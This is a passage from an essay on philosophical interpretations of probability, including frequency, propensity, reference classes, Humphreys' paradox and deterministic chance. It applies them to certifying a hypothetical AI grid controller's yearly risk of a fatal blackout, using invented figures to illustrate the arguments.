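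Another way out of the circle is to replace "probably" with "typically". Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, takes the idea from physics, where a behaviour is typical if almost all starting conditions lead to it. Broken glass stays broken because only very special arrangements of its particles would bring the pieces back together. Likewise, almost all starting conditions for a long series of coin tosses lead to about half heads. Kerrich, for example, tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. Physicists measure "almost all" by the size of a region in the space of possible positions and momenta. Hubert uses that measure only to tell large regions from small ones, so it need not already be a probability. Wilhelm (2025), in *Typicality First*, interprets the law of large numbers to mean that an event's probability typically, rather than probably, approximates its frequency.

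This removes the word "probability" from the definition, if one accepts that the measure of size is not a probability under another name, but the definition still describes long runs. At a rate of one in 10,000 per year, more than 99% of forty-year deployments would pass without a fatal blackout, and at one in a million practically all would. A typical forty years therefore looks the same for both controllers, although one meets the limit and the other exceeds it by a factor of 100. Hubert accepts that his account will not recover every ordinary use of probability and leaves room for a second interpretation alongside it.

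### Three classes for one controller

A frequency also requires a class to count over. Hájek illustrates this *reference class problem* with his own probability of living to eighty. He belongs to the class of males, the class of non-smokers and the class of philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The share who reach eighty presumably differs between these classes, and frequentism gives no single probability for Hájek himself.

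The controller belongs to many classes as well. Suppose that other regions have installed AI controllers too, some of them running the same software, and that an auditor finds these (invented) records:

| Reference class | Years of operation | Years with harm | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of this controller's software | 500 | 1 | 1 in 500 |
| All AI grid controllers | 20,000 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
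| All certified AI systems | 10,000,000 | 5 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

All three rows are correct counts, and the controller belongs to all three classes. It passes if the auditor uses the last row, but exceeds the limit by a factor of 100 on the second row and 2,000 on the first. A developer who wants a licence has a reason to prefer the widest class, which might consist mostly of systems that have nothing to do with electricity.

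A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough data. The software copies are the narrowest class here, but they have had only one blackout in 500 years, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. This class could also be divided further. If 50 of the 500 years came from grids with an old type of relay, and the one blackout happened there, the frequency is 1 in 50 for old relays and 0 in 450 for the rest. Dividing again, by climate or by the age of the power lines, eventually leaves one controller on one grid, which returns us to the single case.

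An engineer would split the class by relay type rather than control-room colour, because relays disconnect overloaded lines. That reason comes from knowing how grids work, not from the counts. Counting alone gives a frequency for any collection of things, however arbitrary. Hájek puts himself in a class with the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and a sandcastle in Santa Monica. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but no one would say that his probability of being under seven feet is one half.

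The reference class problem also arises for other readings of probability, as Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. A modeller who assigns a credence has to decide which facts about the grid to take into account. But for a frequentist the choice of class is part of what the certified figure means, so two auditors who choose different classes are estimating different quantities, and their figures can differ without contradiction.

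Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from using a statistical method to predict many at once. They argue that statistical tools cannot solve the first problem but that scale helps with the second. The regional grid is an example of the first.

### Counting over a fleet of copies

Installing the controller in more places would provide more cases. Regulators of reactors and airliners can at least count accidents across many similar machines. If 1,000 regions installed identical controllers, together they would gain 1,000 grid-years of experience every year.

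Even a large fleet would take a long time to confirm a rate this low. If the true rate were one in a million per year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no fatal blackout in three million grid-years. A statistician who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower therefore needs about three million grid-years without a fatal blackout, which would take the fleet of 1,000 about 3,000 years.

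That sum assumes that the grids fail independently, which is unlikely when they all run copies of one program. The copies share every software fault and may all receive the same faulty update on the same day. A heat wave can cover several regions at once, and neighbouring grids are connected, so a mistake in one can overload lines in the next.

In the extreme case, all 1,000 copies fail together or not at all. A year without a blackout then gives no more evidence about the controller than a year on a single grid, and 3,000 quiet years support a limit of only about 1 in 1,000 per year. The risk to the country also depends on whether failures are shared. If each grid is certified at one in a million per year and the copies fail independently, the probability of at least one fatal blackout in a year is about 1 in 1,000, and usually only one grid would be affected. If the copies all fail together,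 the probability is one in a million, but all 1,000 grids black out at once. The expected number of blackouts per year is 0.001 in both cases. Real fleets lie somewhere between, and the record of a fleet that has not yet had a shared failure doesn't show where.

### Counting simulated years

A verifier can quickly simulate a million years. It picks a theory from the world model at random, weighted by posterior probability, runs the controller for a simulated year, records whether a fatal blackout occurs, and repeats. Reliably distinguishing a yearly risk of 9.1 in 10 million from one of 10 in 10 million takes about a billion simulated years, which may require a lot of computation.

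These runs happen, so the share with a blackout is an actual frequency. The programmer can also make them independent by construction, which no one can do for real grids. The difficulties with endless series therefore largely disappear. But the verifier has counted only what happens in the model. If the model leaves out a way relays can fail, more runs won't reveal it.

A further gap arises when the world model contains more than one theory. The simulated runs mix grids that have the relay fault with grids that don't, but the real region has only one set of relays. If the controller ran on that grid forever with its relays unchanged, the share of blackout years would settle near 1 in 100 million or near 1 in 10. If A or B is true, the long-run frequency on this grid cannot be 9.1 in 10 million.

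The simulation turns the posterior weights into shares of runs, so a frequentist who accepts the figure because it was counted from those runs also accepts the weights.

### Counting certificates that prove wrong

The remaining option is to count certificates, much as statisticians count confidence intervals. A procedure for 95% intervals captures the true value in 95% of its uses, but any particular interval either contains the value or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues' second bound, which fails with probability at most δ if the true theory has enough prior weight, can be read the same way. Over many uses, at most a share δ of the bounds would ever be too low.

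This frequency has two advantages. It exists even if each system is unique, because it is a frequency among certificates, and a certifier may issue thousands of them. Observed harms can also reveal bad certificates. Suppose that a certifier has issued 10,000 certificates, each with a limit of one in a million per year, and that 100 of them are badly wrong because the system has a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm each year. Within ten years, about 65 of those 100 systems would cause harm. If all the certificates were right, the expected number of harms from all 10,000 systems over those ten years would be at most 0.1.

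Meeting the target also requires a very reliable certifier. If 1% of certified systems have a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm each year, the average chance is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the certified figure. For mistakes of this size to add no more than one in a million to the average, at most one certificate in 100,000 could be wrong. To confirm that a certifier is that reliable, someone would have to follow several hundred thousand certified systems long enough to notice the bad ones.

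A certifier's 1% error rate describes the certifier, as a false-positive rate describes a laboratory test. The grid's regulator would still lack the figure that the certificate seems to provide for this particular controller, which might be one of the sound 99% or one of the rest. The problem of choosing a reference class also returns. A certifier that rarely errs about warehouse robots could err often about power grids, and pooling the two would hide that.

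## The figure as a physical tendency of the system

The grid's regulator wants a figure for one controller. A frequency always belongs to a class, but a single grid can have a propensity, a physical tendency to produce an outcome. If the certificate states a propensity, it is true or false from the controller's first day, even if the region scraps the controller a week later.

### From outcomes to the set-up behind them

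By 1910 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described probability as a physical tendency. He wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property much like a person's habit, which would show itself fully only over an endless series of throws. The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed the propensity theory in 1957 and developed it in *A propensity interpretation of probability* (1959). He wanted to make sense of the probabilities that quantum mechanics gives for single cases, such as a one-half probability that a particular radium atom will decay within 1,600 years.

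*Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (Eagle, 2004) also retells Popper's argument against frequentism, which uses two dice. One die is loaded and lands six a quarter of the time, while the other is fair. Someone throws the loaded die many times, with one or two throws of the fair die mixed in. Very nearly a quarter of all the throws in the series land six, so a frequentist has to give each fair throw a 1/4 probability of landing six. But that probability should be 1/6, because the die is fair.

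A frequentist can reply that the fair throws don't belong in that series. Popper pointed out that this reply sorts outcomes by how they were produced. He thought that if the conditions producing the outcomes determine which series count, the probability belongs to those conditions.

Propensities are *dispositions*, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if no one ever strikes it, and a controller can have a propensity to cause blackouts before anyone installs it on the grid it was built for. But a fragile glass normally breaks when someone hits it hard enough, whereas a grid with a 1 in 10 propensity to black out this year will probably get through the year without a blackout.

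### A tendency over many years or in this one

Donald Gillies, in *Varieties of propensity* (2000), distinguishes two kinds of propensity theory. In a *long-run* theory, a propensity is the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce frequencies close to the probability over many repetitions. In a *single-case* theory, a propensity is the tendency to produce a particular result on a specific occasion.

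The number means something different in long-run and single-case propensity theories. In Popper's early, long-run theory, a fair die has an extremely strong tendency to land three in about one sixth of a long series of throws. One sixth is the frequency the die tends to produce, not the strength of the tendency. In philosopher Ronald Giere's 1973 single-case theory, the die has a weak tendency to land three on a particular throw, and one sixth is the strength of that tendency.

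Gillies defends a long-run theory in which the series of repetitions is long but not infinite. For a limit of one in a million per year, the series would have to last millions of years, and the grid won't last that long. The certificate would still describe repetitions that never take place, as it does for a hypothetical frequentist. The long-run theorist can, however, point to the existing lines, relays and software that would produce those frequencies. But Eagle argues that if the frequency in an endless series fixes the probability, the frequentist's difficulties return, including the frequency's dependence on the order of the series and the possibility that a fair coin lands heads forever.

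Single-case theories fit the regulator's question better. Fetzer's *Statistical probabilities* (1974) contrasted single-case propensities with long-run frequencies, and David Miller and the later Popper also adopted single-case views. The difficulty is explaining why a tendency of 1 in 10 each year should lead to blackouts in about a tenth of the years. The law of large numbers provides the link if the years are independent and all have the same propensity. Hájek objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we can't know such assumptions are true and have to postulate them.

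### What has the tendency

Peirce attributed the propensity to the die itself, whereas Popper attributed it to the whole set-up for throwing the die, including the thrower and the surface.

The certificate is issued for the controller, but the propensity belongs to the controller together with the lines, relays, power plants, customers and human operators. The software can't cause a blackout on a disconnected test bench, but on a grid whose relays share a hidden fault, it might have a propensity of 1 in 10 per year to cause a fatal one. If the grid company replaces the relays, the propensity changes even though the controller's code stays the same.

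It is hard to say where the arrangement ends. In 1990 Popper described propensities as "properties of the whole physical situation", and Eagle thinks he favoured the entire state of the universe. Eagle objects that this includes far too much. A device that could have crushed a coin in mid-air, but didn't, affects what could have happened to the coin, so there seems to be a reason to count it as part of the arrangement.

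An attacker who could break into the grid's network but hasn't is in the same position as that device. If the arrangement includes attackers, its propensity depends on what they are inclined to do, which may change once they read about the new controller. If it leaves attackers out, the certificate applies only to a grid that no one attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking a whole range of human behaviour. Here that would mean considering a range of arrangements, each with its own propensity, and the certificate would have to give an upper bound on the largest.

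The reference class problem also arises for propensities. In a long-run theory, the same year on the grid is a repetition of several set-ups, such as "a grid run by AI" and "a grid with old relays", and these may have different propensities. A single-case theory avoids this by including every detail of the situation. But Eagle raises the philosopher Colin Howson's objection that no two years are alike in every detail, so nothing learned about one year's propensity applies to the next. To estimate this year's risk from last year's data, an engineer must first decide which details matter.

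### A tendency that changes during the year

The arrangement also changes from day to day. Suppose the propensity for a fatal blackout is 1 in 10 billion on an ordinary day and 900 times higher on a day in a heat wave, when the lines are close to their limits. Suppose also that on 1 January there is an even chance of one 20-day heat wave that summer.

| Kind of year | Chance of a fatal blackout |
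|---|---|
| With the heat wave | 1.83 in a million |
| Without it | 0.04 in a million |
| As of 1 January, before anyone knows | 0.94 in a million |

The controller gets its certificate on 1 January because its propensity for harm over the year, 0.94 in a million, is below the limit. That figure averages over summers with and without a heat wave and adds up the risk from 365 days, most of which contribute almost nothing. If a heat wave starts on 1 July, the propensity for harm over the rest of the year is about 1.8 in a million, well above the limit. If the summer stays cool, it is about 1 in 100 million by 1 October.

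The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, describes a single-case view of this kind, in which a propensity has a starting value that changes as events occur. On that view, 0.94 in a million can be a real propensity of the grid as it stands on 1 January, provided the weather is itself a matter of chance. We can infer little from it about the grid in July, when the operators may have to decide whether to take over from the controller. In a long-run theory, 0.94 in a million belongs to the repeatable conditions "one year on this grid", and a hot day is a different set of conditions with its own propensity.

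### Humphreys' paradox

In 1985 Humphreys raised a problem for reading probabilities as physical tendencies. A hidden flaw can have a tendency to cause a blackout, so the probability of a blackout given a flaw can be read this way. From that probability, the probability of a flaw and the probability of a blackout without one, we can also calculate the probability of a flaw given a blackout. This result can't be read as a tendency, because a blackout has no tendency to have been caused by a flaw.

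Suppose that maintenance crews will work on the relays in March. On 1 January, the propensity for their work to leave a hidden flaw is 5 in a million. If there is a flaw, the propensity for a fatal blackout in August is 1 in 10, and if there is none, it is 1 in 10 million. The total propensity for an August blackout is then

0.000005 × 0.1 + 0.999995 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0000006

Bayes' theorem turns this round to give the probability of a flaw in March, given a blackout in August:

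P(flaw | blackout) = (0.000005 × 0.1) / 0.0000006 ≈ 0.83

The figure 0.83 makes sense as a credence, since investigators who come to the region in September should be about 83% confident that the relays have the flaw. It also makes sense as a frequency, since in a very long series of such years, about 83% of the blackouts would follow a flaw. But if it is a propensity, it seems to be a tendency of the August blackout to cause a flaw the previous March.

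Humphreys discusses three principles that someone might use to give the backward propensity a value:

| Principle | Reason | Propensity for a flaw, given a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | Later events leave the propensity for earlier ones unchanged | 0.000005 |
| Zero influence | A later event has no causal influence on an earlier one | 0 |
| Fixity | By August the flaw is either there or not | 0 or 1 |

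None of them gives 0.83. Humphreys' own example was a photon that may or may not reach a half-silvered mirror and, if it does, may or may not pass through. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 1. Under conditional independence, the propensity to reach the mirror doesn't depend on whether the photon later passes through, so the value stays below 1. Humphreys concludes that conditional single-case propensities cannot be standard probabilities.

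### Replies to the paradox

Miller, and McCurdy in *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996), attribute all the propensities to the arrangement as it is at the start. On 1 January the grid has a propensity of 6 in 10 million to have an August blackout that year, and of 5 in 10 million to have a March flaw and then an August blackout. The 0.83 is the second number divided by the first. Miller thinks the paradox comes from misreading "given that" as looking back from August, when it means supposing, on 1 January, that the year will include a blackout.

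Humphreys agrees that this saves the mathematics, but he objects that no tendency then connects the blackout with the flaw, because we have only two unconditional propensities and their ratio. The same problem arises in the forward direction, from flaw to blackout. We wanted the 1 in 10 to express how much the flaw physically weakens the grid, but it becomes a ratio fixed on 1 January. This loss is acceptable for the certificate, because the annual figure is itself an unconditional propensity, and if the flaw does appear in March, the grid has a new one from then on.

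The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar reply. Each set-up has its own probability function, and within it we can define conditional probabilities in the usual way. A die then has a probability of landing two given that it lands even, although landing even doesn't cause it to land two.

Gillies answers by interpreting the probability as a tendency over many repetitions. In an example from the philosophers John Earman and Wesley Salmon, one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, 1% of them defective, and another makes 200, 2% of them defective. The probability that a defective frisbee came from the first machine is 2/3, because 8 of the 12 defective ones did. For Gillies this means that if we pick a frisbee each day and count only the days on which it is defective, the first machine will tend to have made it about two thirds of the time. For the grid, we would repeat the year many times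 and look only at the years with a blackout. Humphreys replies that this makes probabilities relative to a reference class again, which propensities were supposed to avoid. According to *A critique of empiricist propensity theories*, Gillies' theory is also still open to a variant of the paradox, because it identifies propensities with probabilities.

One could also stop identifying propensities with probabilities. Fetzer and Donald Nute developed a separate "probabilistic causal calculus" for propensities, but the results of a verifier that adds and multiplies by the ordinary rules might not hold in it. *Propensities and pragmatism* recommends returning to Peirce's view, in which dispositions need not be probabilities. The grid's tendency would then explain the probability of a blackout without being that probability.

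### Whether a propensity explains anything

Even without the paradox, critics think the word "propensity" explains very little. Eagle compares it to the "dormitive virtue" that is supposed to explain why a drug puts people to sleep. Someone who asks what makes the probability of a blackout one in a million learns nothing from the answer "a propensity of one in a million". The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, whom Hájek quotes, says that the label "does little to indicate just what this property is".

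Giere compares propensities to physical quantities such as electric charge. Hitchcock replies that physicists found by experiment that charge comes in two kinds and that like charges repel, and asks what experiment could show that propensities add up. Eagle makes the same complaint about the probability axioms. Someone who takes probabilities to be degrees of belief can argue that people who violate the axioms will accept bets that are sure to lose money. The propensity theorist has no comparable argument for why the tendency to black out in winter and the tendency to black out for the first time in the rest of the year must sum to the annual tendency.

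Gillies himself complains that single-case propensities are untestable, "metaphysical rather than scientific". Eagle adds that any observed frequency is compatible with any propensity strictly between 0 and 1. This is a serious problem for the grid because forty years without a fatal blackout can hardly distinguish a yearly risk of one in a million from one in 10,000.

Propensity theorists answer that we know propensities through theories, as we know forces. Popper introduced propensities to explain frequencies, as physicists introduced forces to explain accelerations. The philosopher D. H. Mellor later identified a chance as whichever property of the set-up makes the frequencies approach the right limit. Measuring a grid's propensity can rely on a theory of grids, just as measuring a force can rely on a theory of motion.

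Suppose that a fatal blackout requires both a main relay and its backup to stick during an overload, that overloads happen once a year, and that each relay sticks once in 1,000 times. If the relays fail independently, the propensity is one in a million per year. Engineers can test 100,000 relays on a bench and expect about 100 to stick, which would be good evidence for the 1 in 1,000. But this tests only part of the theory behind the one-in-a-million figure, because it doesn't show that relays on the same grid fail independently. If a shared defect makes both stick once in 10,000 overloads, the propensity is about a hundred times higher.

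Eagle replies that picking out a property by its role doesn't say what the property is. If frequentism were true, the frequency would play that role, and frequentism would count as a propensity theory. Hájek adds that the roles may conflict. Propensities that guide rational belief should obey the probability axioms, but Humphreys' paradox suggests that causal tendencies don't. Eagle's objection matters less to a regulator than to a philosopher, because the theory of the relays already gives the claim definite content. For the same reason, the word "propensity" adds little to that theory.

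### One theory's chance and the average over theories

If theory B from the verifier's world model is true, its figure of 1 in 10 per year can be read as the propensity of the controller and this grid. If theory A is true, the propensity is 1 in 100 million. Giere and Mellor would also require that the grid not be deterministic. If both theories are false, neither number has to be a propensity.

The model-averaged figure of 9.1 in 10 million isn't a propensity of the grid under either theory. According to *Physical probability as a propensity* (1982), a coin's propensity is closely tied to how matter is distributed in the coin, and the coin can have that propensity even if no one knows about it. The averaged figure, by contrast, depends on what people know, so inspecting the relays would change it without changing the grid.

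The same arithmetic would give a propensity if the grid's relays hadn't been made yet and the factory had a propensity of 9 in a million to produce a faulty set. The factory and the grid together would then have a propensity of about 9.1 in 10 million to produce a fatal blackout in the controller's first year. Once the relays are in place, the grid's own propensity is 1 in 10 if they are faulty and 1 in 100 million if they are not.

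The verifier's weights are posterior weights, which Bayes' theorem computes backwards from data to theories. They don't come from a factory of this kind. The years without a blackout have no tendency to make the relays free of flaws, just as the August blackout had no tendency to cause a flaw in them in March.

The cautious-theory bound of 1 in 10 is different because it comes from B alone. It equals the grid's propensity if B is true and is far higher than the propensity if A is true. As a claim about propensity, "below one in a million" is true under A but too low by a factor of 100,000 under B.

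## Whether a deterministic network or simulator can have a chance of harm

Giere and Mellor would accept the yearly figures in theories A and B as propensities only if the grid is not deterministic. At least one part of the grid, the controller's neural network, may be deterministic. Once the developers have trained the network, fixed its weights and installed it, the same input always produces the same command. If we assume for simplicity that the input also determines how the rest of the grid responds, then every input x is either fatal, with f(x) = 1, or harmless, with f(x) = 0. No input has a value of one in a million, so that number can't come from the network alone.

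### The operating profile

The number comes mostly from how often the controller meets each input. Engineers call this distribution the *operating profile*. Brookhaven National Laboratory explains the idea in the NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), which it wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its example is an input that is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%. If a program always fails on 0 and never on 1, its probability of failure is 0.3, although nothing inside the program is random. With more inputs, the calculation is

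p = Σ P(x) × f(x)

where P(x) is the share of input x in the profile. The sum adds up the shares of all the fatal inputs.

Suppose that a million of the controller's commands each year reroute power between lines, and that only these can cause a fatal blackout. If one in a trillion of the inputs behind them is fatal, the probability of at least one fatal input in a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶

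or one in a million. Now suppose that more households start charging cars in the evening, and the fatal inputs become twice as common. The figure doubles to two in a million and the controller exceeds its limit, although no one has changed a line of its code.

This calculation treats each decision as an independent draw from the profile. In practice, similar inputs come in runs, because the grid changes little from one minute to the next. For the same number of fatal inputs, clustering lowers the probability of meeting at least one in a year, as it does for blackouts, so assuming independence is cautious here.

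Brookhaven's engineers use a separate profile for each accident scenario, because software can behave differently in unusual conditions. Suppose that all the fatal inputs occur during storms, which account for 1% of the rerouting commands. Tests run only in calm weather would then never reveal a failure. One in 10 billion storm inputs would be fatal, and a year with three times as many storm commands would have three times the risk.

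### Random numbers and rounding

Many AI systems also use random numbers. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) and usually picks one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the output as a draw from a distribution until someone fixes the state of the pseudo-random number generator. If the weights, the input and the numerical environment are also fixed, the output becomes a function of its inputs. The paper compares this with a simulation, which gives the same result every time it runs with the same seed. The verifier's simulated years will likewise contain the same number of fatal blackouts whenever the same program runs with the same seed.

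If the controller chose its commands like this, the seed would be one more part of x. Suppose that on some input the network gives a fatal command a probability of 1 in 1,000. About one seed in 1,000 leads to that command every time, and the others never do. If the developers instead took the random numbers from a quantum device, even Popper, who accepted chances in quantum physics, could grant that the command was chosen by chance, but the controller would be no safer.

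Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove randomness by always picking the highest-scoring token. The company Thinking Machines sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

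The answers differ because computers round numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the usual version took 26 seconds and the improved repeatable version took 42.

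Batching can change a language model's decision only when its two highest scores are close. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a small language model make 32,640 decisions twice, first processing each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top choice changed in 62 of them (about 0.19%), and in all 62 the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart. None changed when the researchers ran the same texts alone a second time. The effect can also disappear by accident. With one number format, batching made no difference to texts of 512 tokens but did affect texts of 384 tokens in smaller batches, so an engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same output for the same text.

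Suppose the grid company runs its controller on servers shared with other customers. When two commands are nearly tied, the other customers' requests can determine which one the controller issues. Thinking Machines points out that such a server is deterministic if its input includes everyone's requests, but each user sees results vary for no visible reason. An auditor who replays the controller's log on an idle machine might therefore see a safe command where the real controller issued a fatal one. The variation also matters at temperatures above zero because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes, small differences in token probabilities can change which tokens the model samples.

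All of this adds inputs, but f(x) is still 0 or 1 once x includes the seed and the batch size, so the probability has to come from the distribution of x.

### The case against chance in a deterministic world

The weather and the customers that produce the controller's inputs also obey physical laws. If those laws are deterministic, the complete state of the world on 1 January settles whether a fatal blackout will occur that year. Popper and the philosopher David Lewis thought that objective physical probabilities were incompatible with determinism. Lewis argued that if determinism makes a fair coin's chance of landing heads 0 or 1, that chance can't also be 50%. *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?* (2017) calls people who hold this view *incompatibilists*.

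Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007), defends incompatibilism by arguing that in a deterministic world only a function with the values 0 and 1 can do what a chance is supposed to do. Three of his arguments apply to a claim, made on 1 January, that the chance of a fatal blackout in August is one in a million.

Lewis held that someone who knows the chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance, even if they also know the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far. But in a deterministic world, someone with all that knowledge could work out whether a blackout will happen and would be certain either way, so on Lewis's view its chance could only be 0 or 1.

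An event with a chance above zero must be able to happen given the same past and laws. A deterministic world has only one future that fits its past and laws, so if that future contains no August blackout, the chance of one is zero.

Schaffer also thinks that the laws and the past together should fix the chances. If the laws are deterministic, they and the past settle whether the blackout happens, so its chance can only be 0 or 1.

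On this view, if the certificate states a chance, it is true in any year when the controller causes no fatal blackout, and false otherwise. Actual frequentism implies the same for a single year.

On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, the laws of physics are not deterministic, so the blackout may have a chance between 0 and 1. That would not show that the certified figure is correct, because the verifier calculates it from a model of relays, weather and demand. The quantum chance of a blackout, given the exact state of every particle on 1 January, might be very different, and no one knows how to calculate it.

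### Chance at a higher level

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, replies that deterministic worlds can have chances because not all laws are about particles. Suppose a gardener crosses two pea plants that each carry both versions of the gene for pea shape and both versions of the gene for pea colour. Mendel's laws give a chance of 0.25 that an offspring has matching copies of the shape gene and matching copies of the colour gene, even if every particle in the plants moves deterministically. For Glynn, chances are relative to a level of description, so this outcome has a chance of 0.25 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of particles.

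Barry Loewer defends chance under determinism differently, by adding to the laws of physics a probability distribution over the universe's possible starting states. The chance of a later event comes from that distribution and what has happened since. *The Third Way on Objective Probability* (Hoefer 2007) also allows chance under determinism, but bases it on the overall pattern of events that actually happen. Coin tosses are common enough to form a pattern, but the controller may never cause a fatal blackout. On Hoefer's view, the chance of a fatal blackout would then have to come from patterns in more common events, such as relay failures and heat waves.

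McCoy (2019), in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, rejects all such compromises. Defenders of these compromises often point to classical statistical mechanics, which uses probabilities to describe heat and gases while assuming that the particles move deterministically. McCoy thinks this poses no problem for someone who denies that deterministic worlds have chances.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, use a mathematical model to argue against the common suspicion that higher-level chance is only our ignorance of the details. They describe a system's history as a path through its possible states and call it deterministic if, at every time, its past allows only one future. They then group the detailed states into coarser ones, for example by rounding each number to the nearest whole number. Different paths can then look the same for a while before separating, so a history that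 is deterministic in detail can have several possible futures at the coarser level.

Suppose a screen in the grid's control room shows the voltage on a line to the nearest kilovolt. The true voltage is 399.7 on Monday and 400.3 on Tuesday, so the screen shows 400 on both days. The voltage then falls sharply on Monday and recovers on Tuesday. The reading "400" therefore had two possible futures, although each true voltage had only one. List and Pivato show that a history described at this coarser level can have chances that meet all the conditions in their version of Schaffer's list. They consider it a category mistake to ask for the chance of a screen-level event given the exact voltage, because the question mixes two levels.

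Branching allows for a chance of harm, but the value of that chance has to come from laws at the same level, as it does for the peas. Relays of one type may fail at a stable enough rate for a similar law to hold, but no one has found a law for how often a new AI controller receives a fatal input on a changing grid.

The controller also differs from the peas in that its details can be inspected. No one can track every particle in a pea plant, so geneticists lose little by ignoring the particles. The controller's weights are on a disk, and the developers can run any input through the network to see what it does. Whether a given input is fatal therefore isn't a matter of chance at the level where the developers work. Which inputs arrive is a better candidate for chance, since the developers can't know next summer's weather in detail.

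By List and Pivato's test, a probability is purely a matter of belief if it becomes 0 or 1 for someone who knows everything that has happened so far at the chosen level of description. Halfway through a recording of an old football match, we may give our team a two-thirds probability of winning. Someone with complete records of past matches already knows the result, though those records wouldn't settle tomorrow's match.

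On this test, the verifier's weight on theory B is only a degree of belief at any level that includes the condition of the relays. Theory B's 1 in 10 can still be a chance, because the full history of the grid's equipment doesn't reveal which storms are coming.

### A wheel that settles near one half

The *method of arbitrary functions* is another way to derive probabilities from deterministic systems. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré applied it to the roulette wheel, and Eberhard Hopf developed the mathematics in the 1930s. It shows that for some systems the probability of an outcome hardly depends on the probabilities of the starting conditions.

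Take a wheel with 36 equal pockets, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer. How far the wheel turns depends only on how hard the croupier spins it, so each spin has a settled result. The croupier can't control the force exactly, and the distance varies from spin to spin. Suppose that its distribution has a single peak of height M, measured in probability per turn, and let w be the width of a pocket, 1/36 of a turn. Two neighbouring pockets, one red and one black, receive nearly equal shares of the spins, because the distribution changes little between them. Adding up the small differences over the whole range gives

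|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ M × w

For a distribution shaped like a triangle, with the distance varying over the range in the left-hand column, the limits are:

| Range of distances | Peak M | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.2 | between 49.4% and 50.6% |
| 2 turns | 1 | between 47.2% and 52.8% |
| 1/100 of a turn | 200 | anything from 0 to 100% |

A weak croupier and a strong one both get red about half the time, although they start the wheel differently. But a machine that turned the wheel almost exactly the same distance each time could get red on every spin. The philosopher Michael Strevens calls a set-up *microconstant* if each outcome's share is the same in every small range of starting conditions, as it is for red and black here.

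The method can also give very small probabilities. If a hairline painted on the wheel covers a millionth of the rim, and the distance varies over 10 turns as in the table, the probability that the wheel stops with the hairline at the pointer is between 0.6 and 1.4 in a million, wherever the hairline is. This works because the hairline passes the pointer once in every turn.

A few processes on the grid resemble the wheel. In Europe the current goes through 50 cycles a second, and the size of the surge after a lightning strike depends partly on when in the cycle it hits. A strike has about a 1% chance of falling in any given hundredth of the cycle, for almost any reasonable distribution of strike times.

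Most fatal inputs to the controller probably don't recur at regular intervals the way red does on a roulette wheel. They might all require an extreme evening, with record demand, two lines out of service and no wind. They would then be concentrated in one part of the operating profile, and doubling that part's share would double the probability of a fatal input, whereas changing the croupier hardly affects the probability of red.

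The method still needs starting probabilities, because red has no probability unless the wheel's starting speed has a distribution. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow takes them from the initial credences a reasonable person could have. On his account, the resulting chances obey a version of Lewis's principle and can explain long-run frequencies. Wayne Myrvold, a philosopher of physics, also combines credences with the system's dynamics. If the dynamics turn many different reasonable credences about the starting state into nearly the same probability for an outcome, he calls that probability an *epistemic chance*.

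For the grid, two engineers who disagree about when lightning will strike would still agree on the 1%. If they disagree by a factor of two about how common fatal evenings are, their annual figures will also differ by a factor of two, and nothing in the controller's behaviour will resolve the disagreement. Myrvold's approach would give an epistemic chance for the timing of a lightning strike but probably not for the certified figure.

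### Software failures in nuclear engineering

Engineers had to assign failure probabilities to deterministic software long before AI controllers. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues, 2011) describes how some software experts once thought this meaningless, because software fails "systematically" and so has no reliability to measure. The statistician Bev Littlewood argued against this view for decades, in work with Lorenzo Strigini and John Rushby among others. The reply is that "systematic" means only that if a program fails in certain circumstances, it will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. We still don't know which circumstances those are or when they will arise.

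Bishop and colleagues count both kinds of ignorance as "uncertainty-in-the-world", which they separate from doubt about their own assessment. The two kinds seem different for the controller. The time at which a fatal input arrives may be a matter of chance, but training settled which inputs are fatal, and the developers don't know which they are, just as they might not know the condition of the relays.

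A spare copy of a program that always fails on the same inputs also adds little protection. Many reactor protection systems run the same software in several channels, and Brookhaven's engineers assume that a software fault would make all the channels fail together if they receive the same signals. A second copy of the controller on a backup computer would therefore add less protection than an independent backup relay.

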